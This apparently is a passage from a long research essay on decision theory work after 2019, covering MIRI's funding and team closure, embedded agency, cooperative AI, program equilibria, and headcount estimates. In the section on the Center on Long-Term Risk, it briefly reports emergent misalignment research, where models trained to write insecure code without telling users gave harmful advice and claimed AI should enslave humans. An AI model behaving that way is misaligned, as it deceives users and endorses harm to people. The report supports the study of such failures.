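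A committee set the size of the next two grants by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and again in 2020, that the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI were similar to those in its earlier write-ups. Its yearly general support for MIRI had grown from $500,000 to about $3.85 million, although its published opinion of MIRI's research had changed only a little.

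MIRI (2020) reported that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. This exceeded the limit of half that Open Philanthropy had once set. Two smaller funders together gave another $400,000, though one gave only half of the $600,000 MIRI had expected. MIRI said it was in an "unexpectedly good position to grow and support our research team".

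The reviewers' doubts may have mattered earlier, because MIRI might have had several more theorists by 2019 if it had received the larger grant in 2016. But by the end of 2017 MIRI could afford to expand, and it planned to hire mostly software engineers for its new research directions.

### MIRI's income and reserves

MIRI's own figures and its tax filings also show growth up to 2020. These are the years with the clearest figures:

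| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves or net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.6 million | $1.65 million | $2.4–2.6 million in reserve in 2016 |
| 2020 | Not stated | $7.7 million | Not stated |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | $5.3–5.4 million | Not stated |
| 2023 | $1.86 million | $6.88 million | $19.66 million in net assets at year-end |
| 2024 | $1.53 million | $6.51 million | $15.24 million in net assets at year-end |

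The 2015 figures come from Open Philanthropy's review. MIRI (2024) gave the range of its spending from 2019 to 2023, which was highest in 2020 and lowest in 2022. The 2022 income comes from Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the figures for the last two years come from MIRI's *Form 990* (2025). MIRI's surplus in 2018 was 36% of its income, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

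MIRI's income was well below its spending from 2022 to 2024, partly because it had already reduced its research ambitions and so raised less money. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and it explained that it did not need more money because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research. The low income therefore does not by itself support the institutional explanation.

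MIRI had not run out of money when it closed the agent foundations team in June 2024. Six months earlier it had net assets of $19.66 million, enough for almost three years at its 2023 rate of spending. At the end of 2024 it still expected its reserves to last just over two years, and it planned to hire more people for communications and the technical side of regulation. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025.

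MIRI was losing about $5 million a year and had to decide which programmes to keep. It was also unsure whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would fund its policy work. Limited funds may have made its leaders less willing to keep a team they had little hope for. But they had enough money to keep the team, and the reasons they gave were about the research's prospects.

These totals do not show how much MIRI spent on decision theory. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked MIRI to list its outputs and budgets for several years, with costs for individual projects, because it had intentionally kept most of its work private. Decision theory may have received little of the $7.7 million MIRI spent in 2020. If so, MIRI chose to divide the money that way, since its funders had given most of it for general support.

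### The 2021 conversation about decision theory

In about August 2021, Bensinger published *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation in which Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy questioned him, Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI. Beckstead had been the investigator for the 2016 and 2017 grants, but the conversation was about theory, not funding.

Carlsmith had been thinking of FDT as an updateless version of CDT. Garrabrant replied that there were three separate choices, which gave eight possible kinds of theory:

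- Does the agent think of itself as an algorithm that may run in many places, or as one physical object?
- Does it compare its options by conditional probabilities, as in EDT, or by counterfactuals, as in CDT?
- Does it judge its options using everything it has learned, or from an earlier standpoint?

He thought FDT was mostly about the first choice. Bensinger said that the 2017 paper was meant to favour algorithms and updatelessness while leaving the second question open, but had not made this clear. Demski considered only the first question settled, and had at times thought that updatelessness was "doomed" and that researchers would need another way to justify paying in counterfactual mugging. MIRI's researchers therefore disagreed about what their theory included, and they also had to correct Carlsmith's reading of it.

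Demski also complicated the usual account of Newcomb's problem by arguing that an EDT agent would eventually learn to take both boxes if the predictor knew no more about the agent's choice than the agent did. The agent's knowledge of its own choice would then account for any connection between the choice and the prediction, so one-boxing would no longer be evidence that box B contained the money. EDT would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor knew more than the agent.

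Beckstead asked how to apply these ideas in practice. If similar people make similar decisions, how many extra votes should someone expect her candidate to get when she votes? Demski answered that she should estimate how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, after setting aside some of what she knows. He added that this would seldom change whether someone should vote, because anyone who relies on such unusual reasoning belongs to a very small group of similar voters and should mostly act as if she controls a single vote.

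A commenter proposed a simple example that makes the calculation possible. Ten people vote for one of two candidates, A or B. There is an even chance that every voter has a 60% probability of choosing A, and an even chance that the probability is 40%. Suppose the agent treats her own vote as evidence about which case she is in:

- If she votes for A, the first case becomes 60% likely, and each other voter has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% chance of choosing A.
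- If she votes for B, the first case becomes 40% likely, and each other voter has a 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance of choosing A.

With nine other voters, voting for A raises the expected number of their votes for A by 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. An EDT agent would add this to her own vote, while a CDT agent would count only her own vote because it does not cause anyone else's. The example leaves out the hard part of Beckstead's question, which is where the probabilities come from in a real election.

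One reader wondered why Open Philanthropy was suddenly interested in decision theory when it had kept funding MIRI despite doubting this kind of research. A participant, evidently Carlsmith, replied that his interest was mostly personal and that he had been writing an essay on the subject, though he thought it had broader relevance. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* later commented on the essay in detail. Its writer praised the essay as a review of decision theories but did not think the matter important and was writing "recreationally". People were still curious about decision theory, but neither exchange was a step towards funding it.

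The conversation also suggests how few specialists there were. Garrabrant thought the field was so small that, on how CDT and EDT differ for an updateless agent, "whatever Abram says is the 'standard view'".

### Who left, and when

In a field of this size, a few departures could matter a great deal. The main ones were:

- **2017:** Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch left MIRI's research team. Critch moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Their reasons are unknown, although Taylor later described her time at MIRI as very distressing.
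- **After 2018:** Benya Fallenstein, co-author of MIRI's 2014 report on decision theory, left MIRI. The exact date, destination and reason are unknown.
- **2022:** Stuart Armstrong left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to co-found Aligned AI, a company working on how AI systems should extend human values to unfamiliar situations.
- **Early 2023:** Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to the AI company Anthropic. His reason is unknown.
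- **June 2024:** Garrabrant, Demski and the rest of the agent foundations team left when MIRI closed it.

Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch left while MIRI's funding was growing, and their departures probably hurt its machine-learning agenda more than decision theory. They had written that agenda with Yudkowsky in 2016, and Open Philanthropy had noted that Taylor was the only MIRI staff member with much practical experience of machine learning. But LaVictoire and Critch had also worked on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, so decision theory lost some expertise too. Hubinger mostly studied how trained networks might acquire goals their developers did not intend, so his move affected decision theory less.

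Wei Dai had never depended on MIRI for a job, so his turn to metaphilosophy shows that decision theory could lose an important contributor without any change in funding.

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Armstrong had worked on anthropic decision theory, closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement blamed administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The faculty's restrictions did limit research, but by preventing the institute from seeking money that donors might have given. Armstrong had already left, so the closure mainly removed a place where decision theory research could have been done, rather than an active programme.

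### Funding after the team closed

Money became a more serious problem once the researchers lost their MIRI salaries. In August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had applied for grants and other jobs but had not secured any funding. He invited readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular donations. He did not expect this to become his main income, but he would have preferred that to repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications.

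Readers responded warmly to Demski's appeal, and one soon signed up for $500. Another warned that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to earn an annual salary, and several told him to ask for larger sums. One recommended Manifund, a funding platform that would let American donors deduct their gifts from tax. Some readers were willing to pay for Demski's work, but the appeal shows that he had no secure income at the time.

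Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided in 2024 to stop funding several smaller areas. This may have made it harder for unusual research to find support, but its effect on decision theory is unclear. The change came too late to explain the decline after 2019.

Some money for theory was available in 2025, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two recommended grants to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. Together they were about 0.7% of the $34.33 million recommended in that round.

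The fund also recommended money for other theorists whose work belongs to agent foundations or is close to it:

- Eisenstat Research Program: $593,000
- John Wentworth: $258,000
- James Payor: $202,000
- Computational Rational Agents Laboratory: $140,000

With AFFINE's two grants, these come to about $1.44 million, roughly 4% of the total. All were for general support of a person's or group's research, so the share that went to decision theory is unknown. Half of the Eisenstat money was to go through MIRI, which is consistent with the MIRI staff member's statement that the institute still sponsored some alignment research. MIRI itself received a recommendation of $1.607 million, but had to raise matching donations to claim $1.392 million of it.

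AFFINE is an example of this level of support. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* describes a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty fellows, with Demski among the mentors. The organisers believe that incentives in AI safety are "heavily tilted against" open-ended research whose value is hard to show. They wanted to run a second seminar and a longer fellowship, and eventually to support new research organisations. They asked for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months of preparations.

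The seminar covered AI alignment more broadly, so its thirty fellows can't all be counted as new decision theorists. But the organisers had less trouble finding people interested in foundational questions than finding the money to pay them. This lack of money fits the institutional explanation more closely than anything in MIRI's accounts from 2019 to 2023.

Theorists could also apply for money in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million in its main track, with recommendations due in September, and the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $10 million for research on risks from interacting AI agents. Neither set aside money for decision theory, so decision theorists had to compete with other safety work or present their questions as part of another subject.

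## The view that the questions passed into other research

Decision theorists who wanted to present their questions as part of another subject had two main options. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can reach good joint outcomes with each other and with people. Both include problems that MIRI's researchers had called decision theory. If work on those problems moved to these fields, the closure of MIRI's team makes the decline look worse than it was.

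A shared topic is weak evidence that the questions passed into other research, because game theorists were studying cooperation between programs long before MIRI was. It matters more whether researchers in those other fields have to answer the old questions or have found ways to avoid them.

### Decision theory within embedded agency

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. It is bigger than she is, so she cannot model all of it, and it may contain copies of her. AIXI, a definition of an ideal learning agent, describes agents like Alexei well, but nobody has an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

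Garrabrant had already divided MIRI's agent foundations work into four problems, and he and Demski argued that these were parts of one problem. Decision theory was the part about how an agent chooses. In "Embedded Agency", Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to results, and he can pick the input with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because she is part of the world and her choice is a fact about it.

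The five-and-ten problem is a very simple form of the problem of logical counterfactuals. In it, an agent's proofs about its own program lead it to take $5 instead of $10.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, because its hardware could fail, may not solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that 95% case. Uncertainty can also give an agent strange beliefs about acts it seldom takes. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits. Its reasoning has failed if that expectation is why it always goes left.

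Another fix is for the agent to occasionally act at random, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, so the experiment could teach the applicant that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would not hire her if stealing were her regular policy.

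The connection between decision theory and the other problems is clearest for updatelessness. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons, so if she is the kind of person who shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. Before the draw, her expected losses are:

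- Showing low cards: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Never showing a card: 0.5² = $0.25

An updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden, but to choose this policy in advance, she has to foresee the situations it will cover. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she will meet possibilities she hadn't thought of before. A theory of updateless agents therefore also has to explain how an agent models a world it cannot fully imagine.

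This work continued decision theory research under a new name but at the same institution, MIRI, where Demski and Garrabrant both worked. MIRI dropped their team in 2024.

### Embedded agents in machine learning

A group at Google took up the idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), which cites Demski and Garrabrant's paper and develops a mathematical theory of embedded agents. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, is a co-author.

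Some of this research started from a difficulty in reinforcement learning. An agent trained in the usual way learns to do more of what worked in the past, which is sensible if its environment stays the same. But if the environment contains other agents that are also learning, what worked before may not work again. The agent has to predict what the others will do while they are predicting what it will do, so each prediction depends on another, without end.

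Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by having the agent predict itself. Their agent considers many possible "universes", each of which includes the agent and the way it learns. It predicts its actions and observations together, and revises its beliefs about both. An agent that reasons this way can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. They point out that this is the reasoning of EDT. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI, their agent cooperates.

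The payoffs from Dai's puzzle about UDT and CDT agents show how much similarity such an agent needs. It scores 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both betray, 5 for betraying a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a betrayer. Suppose it believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability *s*, whichever choice that is:

- Cooperating: *s* × 3 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = 3*s*
- Betraying: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 5 = 5 − 4*s*

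The agent cooperates if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A CDT agent betrays even an exact copy.

Demski and Garrabrant had asked how an agent's influence over a similar agent should weaken as the two become less alike. The Google group proposes measuring similarity by how well the two agents' programs can be compressed together. Their ideal agent gives more initial probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The ideal agent therefore expects some similarity before it has observed anything.

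Their main result applies only if each agent counts the true universe among its possibilities, a condition known as a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that are just as complicated and must meet it too. The group solved the problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that themselves consult the oracle. The group proved that agents with a grain of truth settle into a kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly as well as it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choice is connected with the others'.

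This is the best evidence that some of MIRI's research passed into machine learning, since the Google group applied a MIRI researcher's tool to a problem that MIRI had named. But the group's agents keep updating on what they observe, so they are not updateless. They also judge acts by conditional probabilities, as EDT does, which avoids having to define logical counterfactuals. Conditional probabilities can be misleading for acts that an agent almost never takes, as the cosmic-ray example shows.

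### The growth of cooperative AI

Cooperative AI grew from several sources at about the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, aims to reduce the risk that advanced AI will cause enormous suffering. It sees conflict between powerful AI systems as one possible cause, and considers making the systems more cooperative one of the most promising remedies. Jesse Clifton, later the center's executive director, wrote its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The agenda drew on decision theory and five other subjects, including game theory and international relations.

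In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and others published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which grew into an agenda for the wider field. They thanked Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI in 2017, and Rohin Shah, who had doubted that MIRI's work on agent foundations would matter for the first powerful AI systems. Shah's involvement shows that someone could be sceptical of MIRI's programme and still take an interest in how AI systems would treat one another.

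The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds this research, made its first major grant to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer directs at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation gave $500,000, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research gave another $3 million. According to the foundation, the grant runs from 2021 to 2025 and supports work on the foundations of decision and game theory. The $3.5 million total is slightly less than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in a single year at the height of its support, but it shows that funders would still pay for theory on related questions.

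In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed an agenda for a game theory of highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the agents game theorists usually study. Conitzer has written that researchers' intuitions about decision theory "start to fall short" for such agents. MIRI had started from a similar idea.

Cooperative AI also had its own sources of researchers. In 2022, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed Clifton as a member of both the Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Emery Cooper began working on *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a project with Caspar Oesterheld, at the Center. These links suggest that cooperative AI was mostly a parallel tradition and that few of its researchers had come from MIRI.

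### Programs that read each other's code

Program equilibrium is the clearest example of a question that both traditions studied. Two players in a single prisoner's dilemma each submit a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code and returns either "cooperate" or "betray". Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld lets a program that never finishes count as betraying.

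The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this definition in 2004. His simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. With the payoffs above, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, each program recognises a copy of itself and cooperates. Each player scores 3.
2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot betrays.
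3. The player who switched then scores 1 for betraying or 0 for cooperating.
4. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it can be when the players are programs that read each other's source code. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Critch, points out that this rule is fragile, because two otherwise identical CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code.

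MIRI researchers and others had already worked on a remedy. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) designed programs that prove facts about one another. A later program of this type, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

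DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is harder to see. Each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which seems circular. But if there were a short enough proof of the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", both programs would find it and cooperate, making the sentence true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the sentence. Critch and colleagues later showed that this argument still works with a limit on the length of proofs, provided the limit is high enough, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem makes cooperation possible here, although it misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

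Program equilibrium does not require a new decision theory. A player's choice of program causally affects what the other program does, because the other program reads it. A CDT agent that expects the other player to submit CliqueBot will submit CliqueBot too. MIRI also wanted to know what an agent should do after somebody has read its code and acted on a prediction, when its choice can no longer affect that prediction. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree on this question, which program equilibrium does not address.

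### Cooperation with partial information

Oesterheld and colleagues came closer to Newcomb's problem in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). They observed that most writing on the problem is about whether to cooperate with an exact copy, and that other similar agents are discussed only informally. In their version of the program game, each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are.

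Suppose both players submit programs that cooperate if the number measuring their similarity is high enough. If one player switches to a program that always betrays, the other program detects the difference and betrays too. The players can therefore sustain cooperation while knowing much less than each other's full code. This turns an informal question from decision theory into a precise one about games. But here too, the other player responds to something it observes, so a CDT agent can accept the reasoning.

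The research has continued outside Carnegie Mellon. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program probabilities for what the other program might be. This setup becomes the usual program game when information is complete and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when there is none. In experiments between these extremes, greater transparency increased how much cooperation could last in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in a model where more successful programs become more common. They also settled an open problem about how DupocBot plays against a related program, and used software to check their proofs.

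### Bargaining without agreement on fairness

Oesterheld and Conitzer also introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are now the main theoretical subject at the Center on Long-Term Risk. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni explains how such a change could help two AIs that each commit to demanding 60% of something before seeing the other's commitment.

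The AIs could agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose they want the same $10, each has an even chance of winning, and a real war would destroy $6 and leave the rest to the winner. Each expects $2 from a real war. If the winner of a simulated war takes the full $10, each expects $5, though neither has lowered its demand. They also don't need to agree on what is fair, which was the difficulty for the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example of a commitment race.

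Less harmful conflict may encourage agents to demand more, so the other side may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to take part. One assumption is that the agents can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni calls this "verifiable logical counterfactuals" and hopes to do without the assumption.

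This question is easier than MIRI's in one respect, although the name suggests that the same problem has returned. A program can respond differently to a different input without contradiction, whereas MIRI asked what would follow if the same program gave a different output for the same input.

Decision theory still matters to the agenda because an AI's views on it could affect whether it accepts a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni notes that such views do not correct themselves. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar argument about an AI that starts with CDT. But DiGiovanni considers such questions less tractable or less urgent than the rest of the agenda and plans to leave them to future AI research assistants. The models he has tried so far are mostly poor at reasoning about decision theory.

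### The Center's turn to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk announced in its *2025 Plans* that most of its research would study language models empirically and be easy for outsiders to understand. It hoped this would build its expertise and help it collaborate with leading AI companies.

It chose to study "personas", the characters that language models take on. It helped to discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

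According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. The Center planned to hire one to three more empirical researchers in 2026, and one conceptual researcher to work on when to intervene. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that six of its eight summer fellows were studying personas and only one was working on safe Pareto improvements. The Center said "very limited capacity" was holding back that agenda. It was running a four-week course to attract more people, and listed decision theory among the useful backgrounds.

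Some theoretical work continues. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists its 2020 agenda under "Earlier research" on its *Research* page but describes it as influential on current priorities. It also lists a 2025 paper, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, under "Decision theory". The paper is about how to choose when an act's distant consequences are impossible to judge, which is a different question from the ones MIRI studied.

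The Center's experience weakens the idea that decision theory had a secure place in cooperative AI. The Center moved away from theory for the same reasons that safety researchers moved from agent foundations to language models, including clearer results and closer ties with AI companies. Funders have moved in a similar direction. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a 2026 programme by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and others that offers up to $1 million per project. The programme funds foundational research, but on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact and how to monitor them.

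### Which questions moved

The four main questions have fared differently:

| Question | Who studies it now | What remains of MIRI's question |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by others | Conitzer and Oesterheld; Duclaux and colleagues; Meulemans and colleagues | What to do after the prediction, when nothing can change it |
| Cooperation between copies | Oesterheld and colleagues, through similarity; Meulemans and colleagues, through self-prediction | How to measure similarity between real systems |
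| Updatelessness | Demski and a few other theorists; it is not central to the newer work described here | How to choose policies for situations the agent did not foresee |
| Logical counterfactuals | Oesterheld's theory of bounded rationality is relevant; DiGiovanni studies an easier relative | A definition, which none of the newer groups described here has taken up |

Researchers in other fields could take over the first two questions because they already had tools for them. Game theorists can analyse programs that read each other, and EDT already explains why someone might cooperate with a copy of themselves. The last two questions are harder to separate from UDT and FDT, which depend on them.

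## How much work remained from 2019 to 2026

All five explanations assume that decision theory research shrank after 2019. No reliable yearly count seems to exist, so anyone measuring the decline has to estimate it from MIRI's publications, staff numbers at safety organisations, and lists of researchers. Most clearly, agent foundations, the wider subject that includes decision theory, became a much smaller share of AI safety. The number of paid positions also fell, mainly because MIRI closed its team. The number of people working on the questions probably fell by less, since some of MIRI's former researchers continued independently and others pursued related questions in new programmes.

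### MIRI's publications

Decision theory was the largest category in MIRI's review of its public research from 2018, with 14 of about 33 write-ups. Eight were about delegating safely to another agent, five about how an agent models a world that contains it, and two about keeping an agent from creating parts with goals of their own. The other four covered several subjects. Garrabrant gave no category a higher grade for progress than decision theory.

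This kind of count gives every piece of work equal weight, so a short forum post by an intern counts as much as a long paper. Demski's argument about when CDT must agree with EDT counts twice because he published it in two parts.

MIRI's policy of keeping new results private is a bigger problem for counting publications. If its researchers wrote 20 pieces on decision theory in each of two years, but published 14 in the first and five in the second, the public count would fall by almost two-thirds although the amount of work had not changed. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose.

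Outsiders cannot correct for this, because the review gave no figure for the private share, and much of the private research was engineering. The agent foundations team kept working, although the move to remote work and changes in membership slowed it down. A fall in MIRI's public output between 2018 and 2022 would therefore be poor evidence that its researchers were doing less decision theory. After 2024, a rise in publications could overstate any increase in research, because researchers who had left MIRI were free to publish work that they might once have kept private.

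### Text analysis of the field

Counting publications across the whole field makes the result less dependent on MIRI. Kirchner and colleagues did a data-driven survey of alignment research in 2022 and found five clusters, which *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists as the alignment of agents, foundational work, the alignment of AI tools, governance, and human values.

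The foundational cluster is much broader than decision theory. It includes agent foundations, research on the incentives that training gives a system, and research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to learn similar concepts. The cluster could stay the same size if research on natural abstractions grew while decision theory shrank. The survey is also from 2022, so it doesn't reflect the effect of MIRI closing its team in 2024.

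Even a narrower cluster would show only decision theory's share of the literature, which can fall while the amount of work stays the same. If researchers published 50 papers on it out of 500 in one year and 50 out of 2,000 a few years later, its share would fall from 10% to 2.5%.

### Staff at safety organisations

Staff numbers allow a rough comparison of absolute size and share. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 70 technical safety organisations with their founding dates, any closing dates, and one staff estimate for each. It puts four of them under agent foundations:

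- MIRI: 10 people, with its technical work ending in 2024
- Dovetail Research: 5
- CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory: 2
- Orthogonal: 1

The first three existed by 2022. Adding up the estimates for the organisations active in each year gives these totals:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations staff | 17 | 8 |
| All technical safety staff | About 400 | 620 |
| Agent foundations' share | About 4% | About 1.3% |

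The 2022 column is approximate because it uses a single staff estimate for every year of an organisation's existence. The post's author estimated at the time that the whole technical field had about 300 people, which would put the 2022 share closer to 6%.

The closure of MIRI's team accounts for the entire net fall in headcount, but only part of the fall in share. If MIRI's ten people had stayed, agent foundations would have had 18 of about 630 technical staff in 2025, or just under 3%. A little less than half of the fall in share would have happened anyway, because the rest of the field was growing.

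These figures probably exaggerate the loss of researchers. The dataset counts people at organisations, so it drops Demski and Garrabrant when they leave MIRI, even though they planned to continue as independent researchers. But none of the four organisations works only on decision theory, so the eight people who remain cannot all count as decision theorists.

The totals for the whole field also have problems. The author found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. A commenter pointed out that this misses many academics who work on safety at institutions that do not use the label, while some people at safety organisations do other work. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Correcting these errors would change the percentages, but agent foundations would still have grown much more slowly than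 the rest of the field.

### The yearly reviews

Since 2023, a group of reviewers has published a yearly "shallow" review that lists active research programmes in technical AI safety, with staff estimates for many of them. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) and about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research). The 2025 edition drew on every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, all posts on the Alignment Forum, and a year of Twitter.

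The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. These are the entries closest to decision theory:

| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Alex Altair's group, now Dovetail | No figure | 2 | No separate figure |
| Tiling | No entry | No entry | 1–10 |
| Conitzer's laboratory | 7 | 1–10 | No separate figure |
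| Center on Long-Term Risk | 15 | 10–50 | No separate figure |

Only Kosoy's programme has a comparable figure for all three years, and it grew slightly. The wide ranges could hide large changes elsewhere, since a programme could shrink from nine people to two and still have an estimate of 1–10. In 2025, Arb Research gave no staff estimate for agent foundations as a whole, but estimated that ten people were working on theory for aligning multiple AIs. That entry includes Conitzer and Oesterheld but also several researchers from other groups, so it cannot be compared with the 2024 figure for Conitzer's laboratory. The figures for the Center on Long-Term Risk include all its staff, most of whom did not work on decision theory.

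The reviewers also missed people who were clearly active. The theory chapter of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names neither Demski nor Garrabrant. The review leaves out an organisation it describes as "Now a governance org", almost certainly MIRI, and does not add entries for the researchers who had just left it. The 2025 edition lists Demski under both agent foundations and tiling, so someone who read only these two editions might conclude that he entered the field that year.

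Counting names, by contrast, can overstate the amount of work. Arb Research lists eight people under agent foundations in 2025, but five of them had appeared in the previous year's entry for Altair's group, which the reviewers had estimated at only two full-time positions. Altair said in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that the group was now called Dovetail.

The publications listed each year can't be added up either, because the same work can appear in two editions under different headings. Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems appears in the 2024 edition as an output of Conitzer's laboratory, and again in 2025 under tools for aligning multiple AIs. Someone searching only the 2025 agent foundations entry would miss it, although it is plainly about decision theory.

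Arb Research estimates that three people work on Kosoy's agenda, compared with more than 500, mostly at AI companies, who work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs. Arb warns that its reviewers mostly catch work that is already clear enough to write a paper about, and that using only public information adds an unknown error. For both reasons, its estimates probably leave out theorists who spend years on an unsolved problem, but they could not plausibly leave out enough people to account for the difference in size from the largest programmes.

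### Where the earlier researchers went

Following individual researchers avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on how a reviewer labels their work. In 2018, MIRI credited four people by name for decision theory pieces, and at least three of them were still doing theoretical research in 2025. Demski was working on tiling and trust between agents. Alex Appel had written a paper with Kosoy as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Garrabrant had moved further from decision theory and written a paper on how causes at different levels of description fit together.

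Two of their former colleagues were also still active. Sam Eisenstat, whose 2018 results for MIRI included one on tiling, had developed a theory of how minds form concepts. James Payor, who joined MIRI's research staff in 2018, had written up a small tiling result.

Others had left the subject or were spending at least some of their time on more practical safety research:

- Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on anthropic decision theory, was studying how to stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.
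- Martín Soto, who had tried to formalise logical updatelessness with Demski, was at the British government's AI Security Institute. His group there tries to prove that safety methods would work if they had enough data and computing power.
- Ben Levinstein, co-author of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, was at Anthropic, as was Joe Carlsmith, who had questioned MIRI's researchers about FDT in 2021.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about commitment races, appears in the 2024 review for a proposal to keep a model's written reasoning honest enough for people to monitor.

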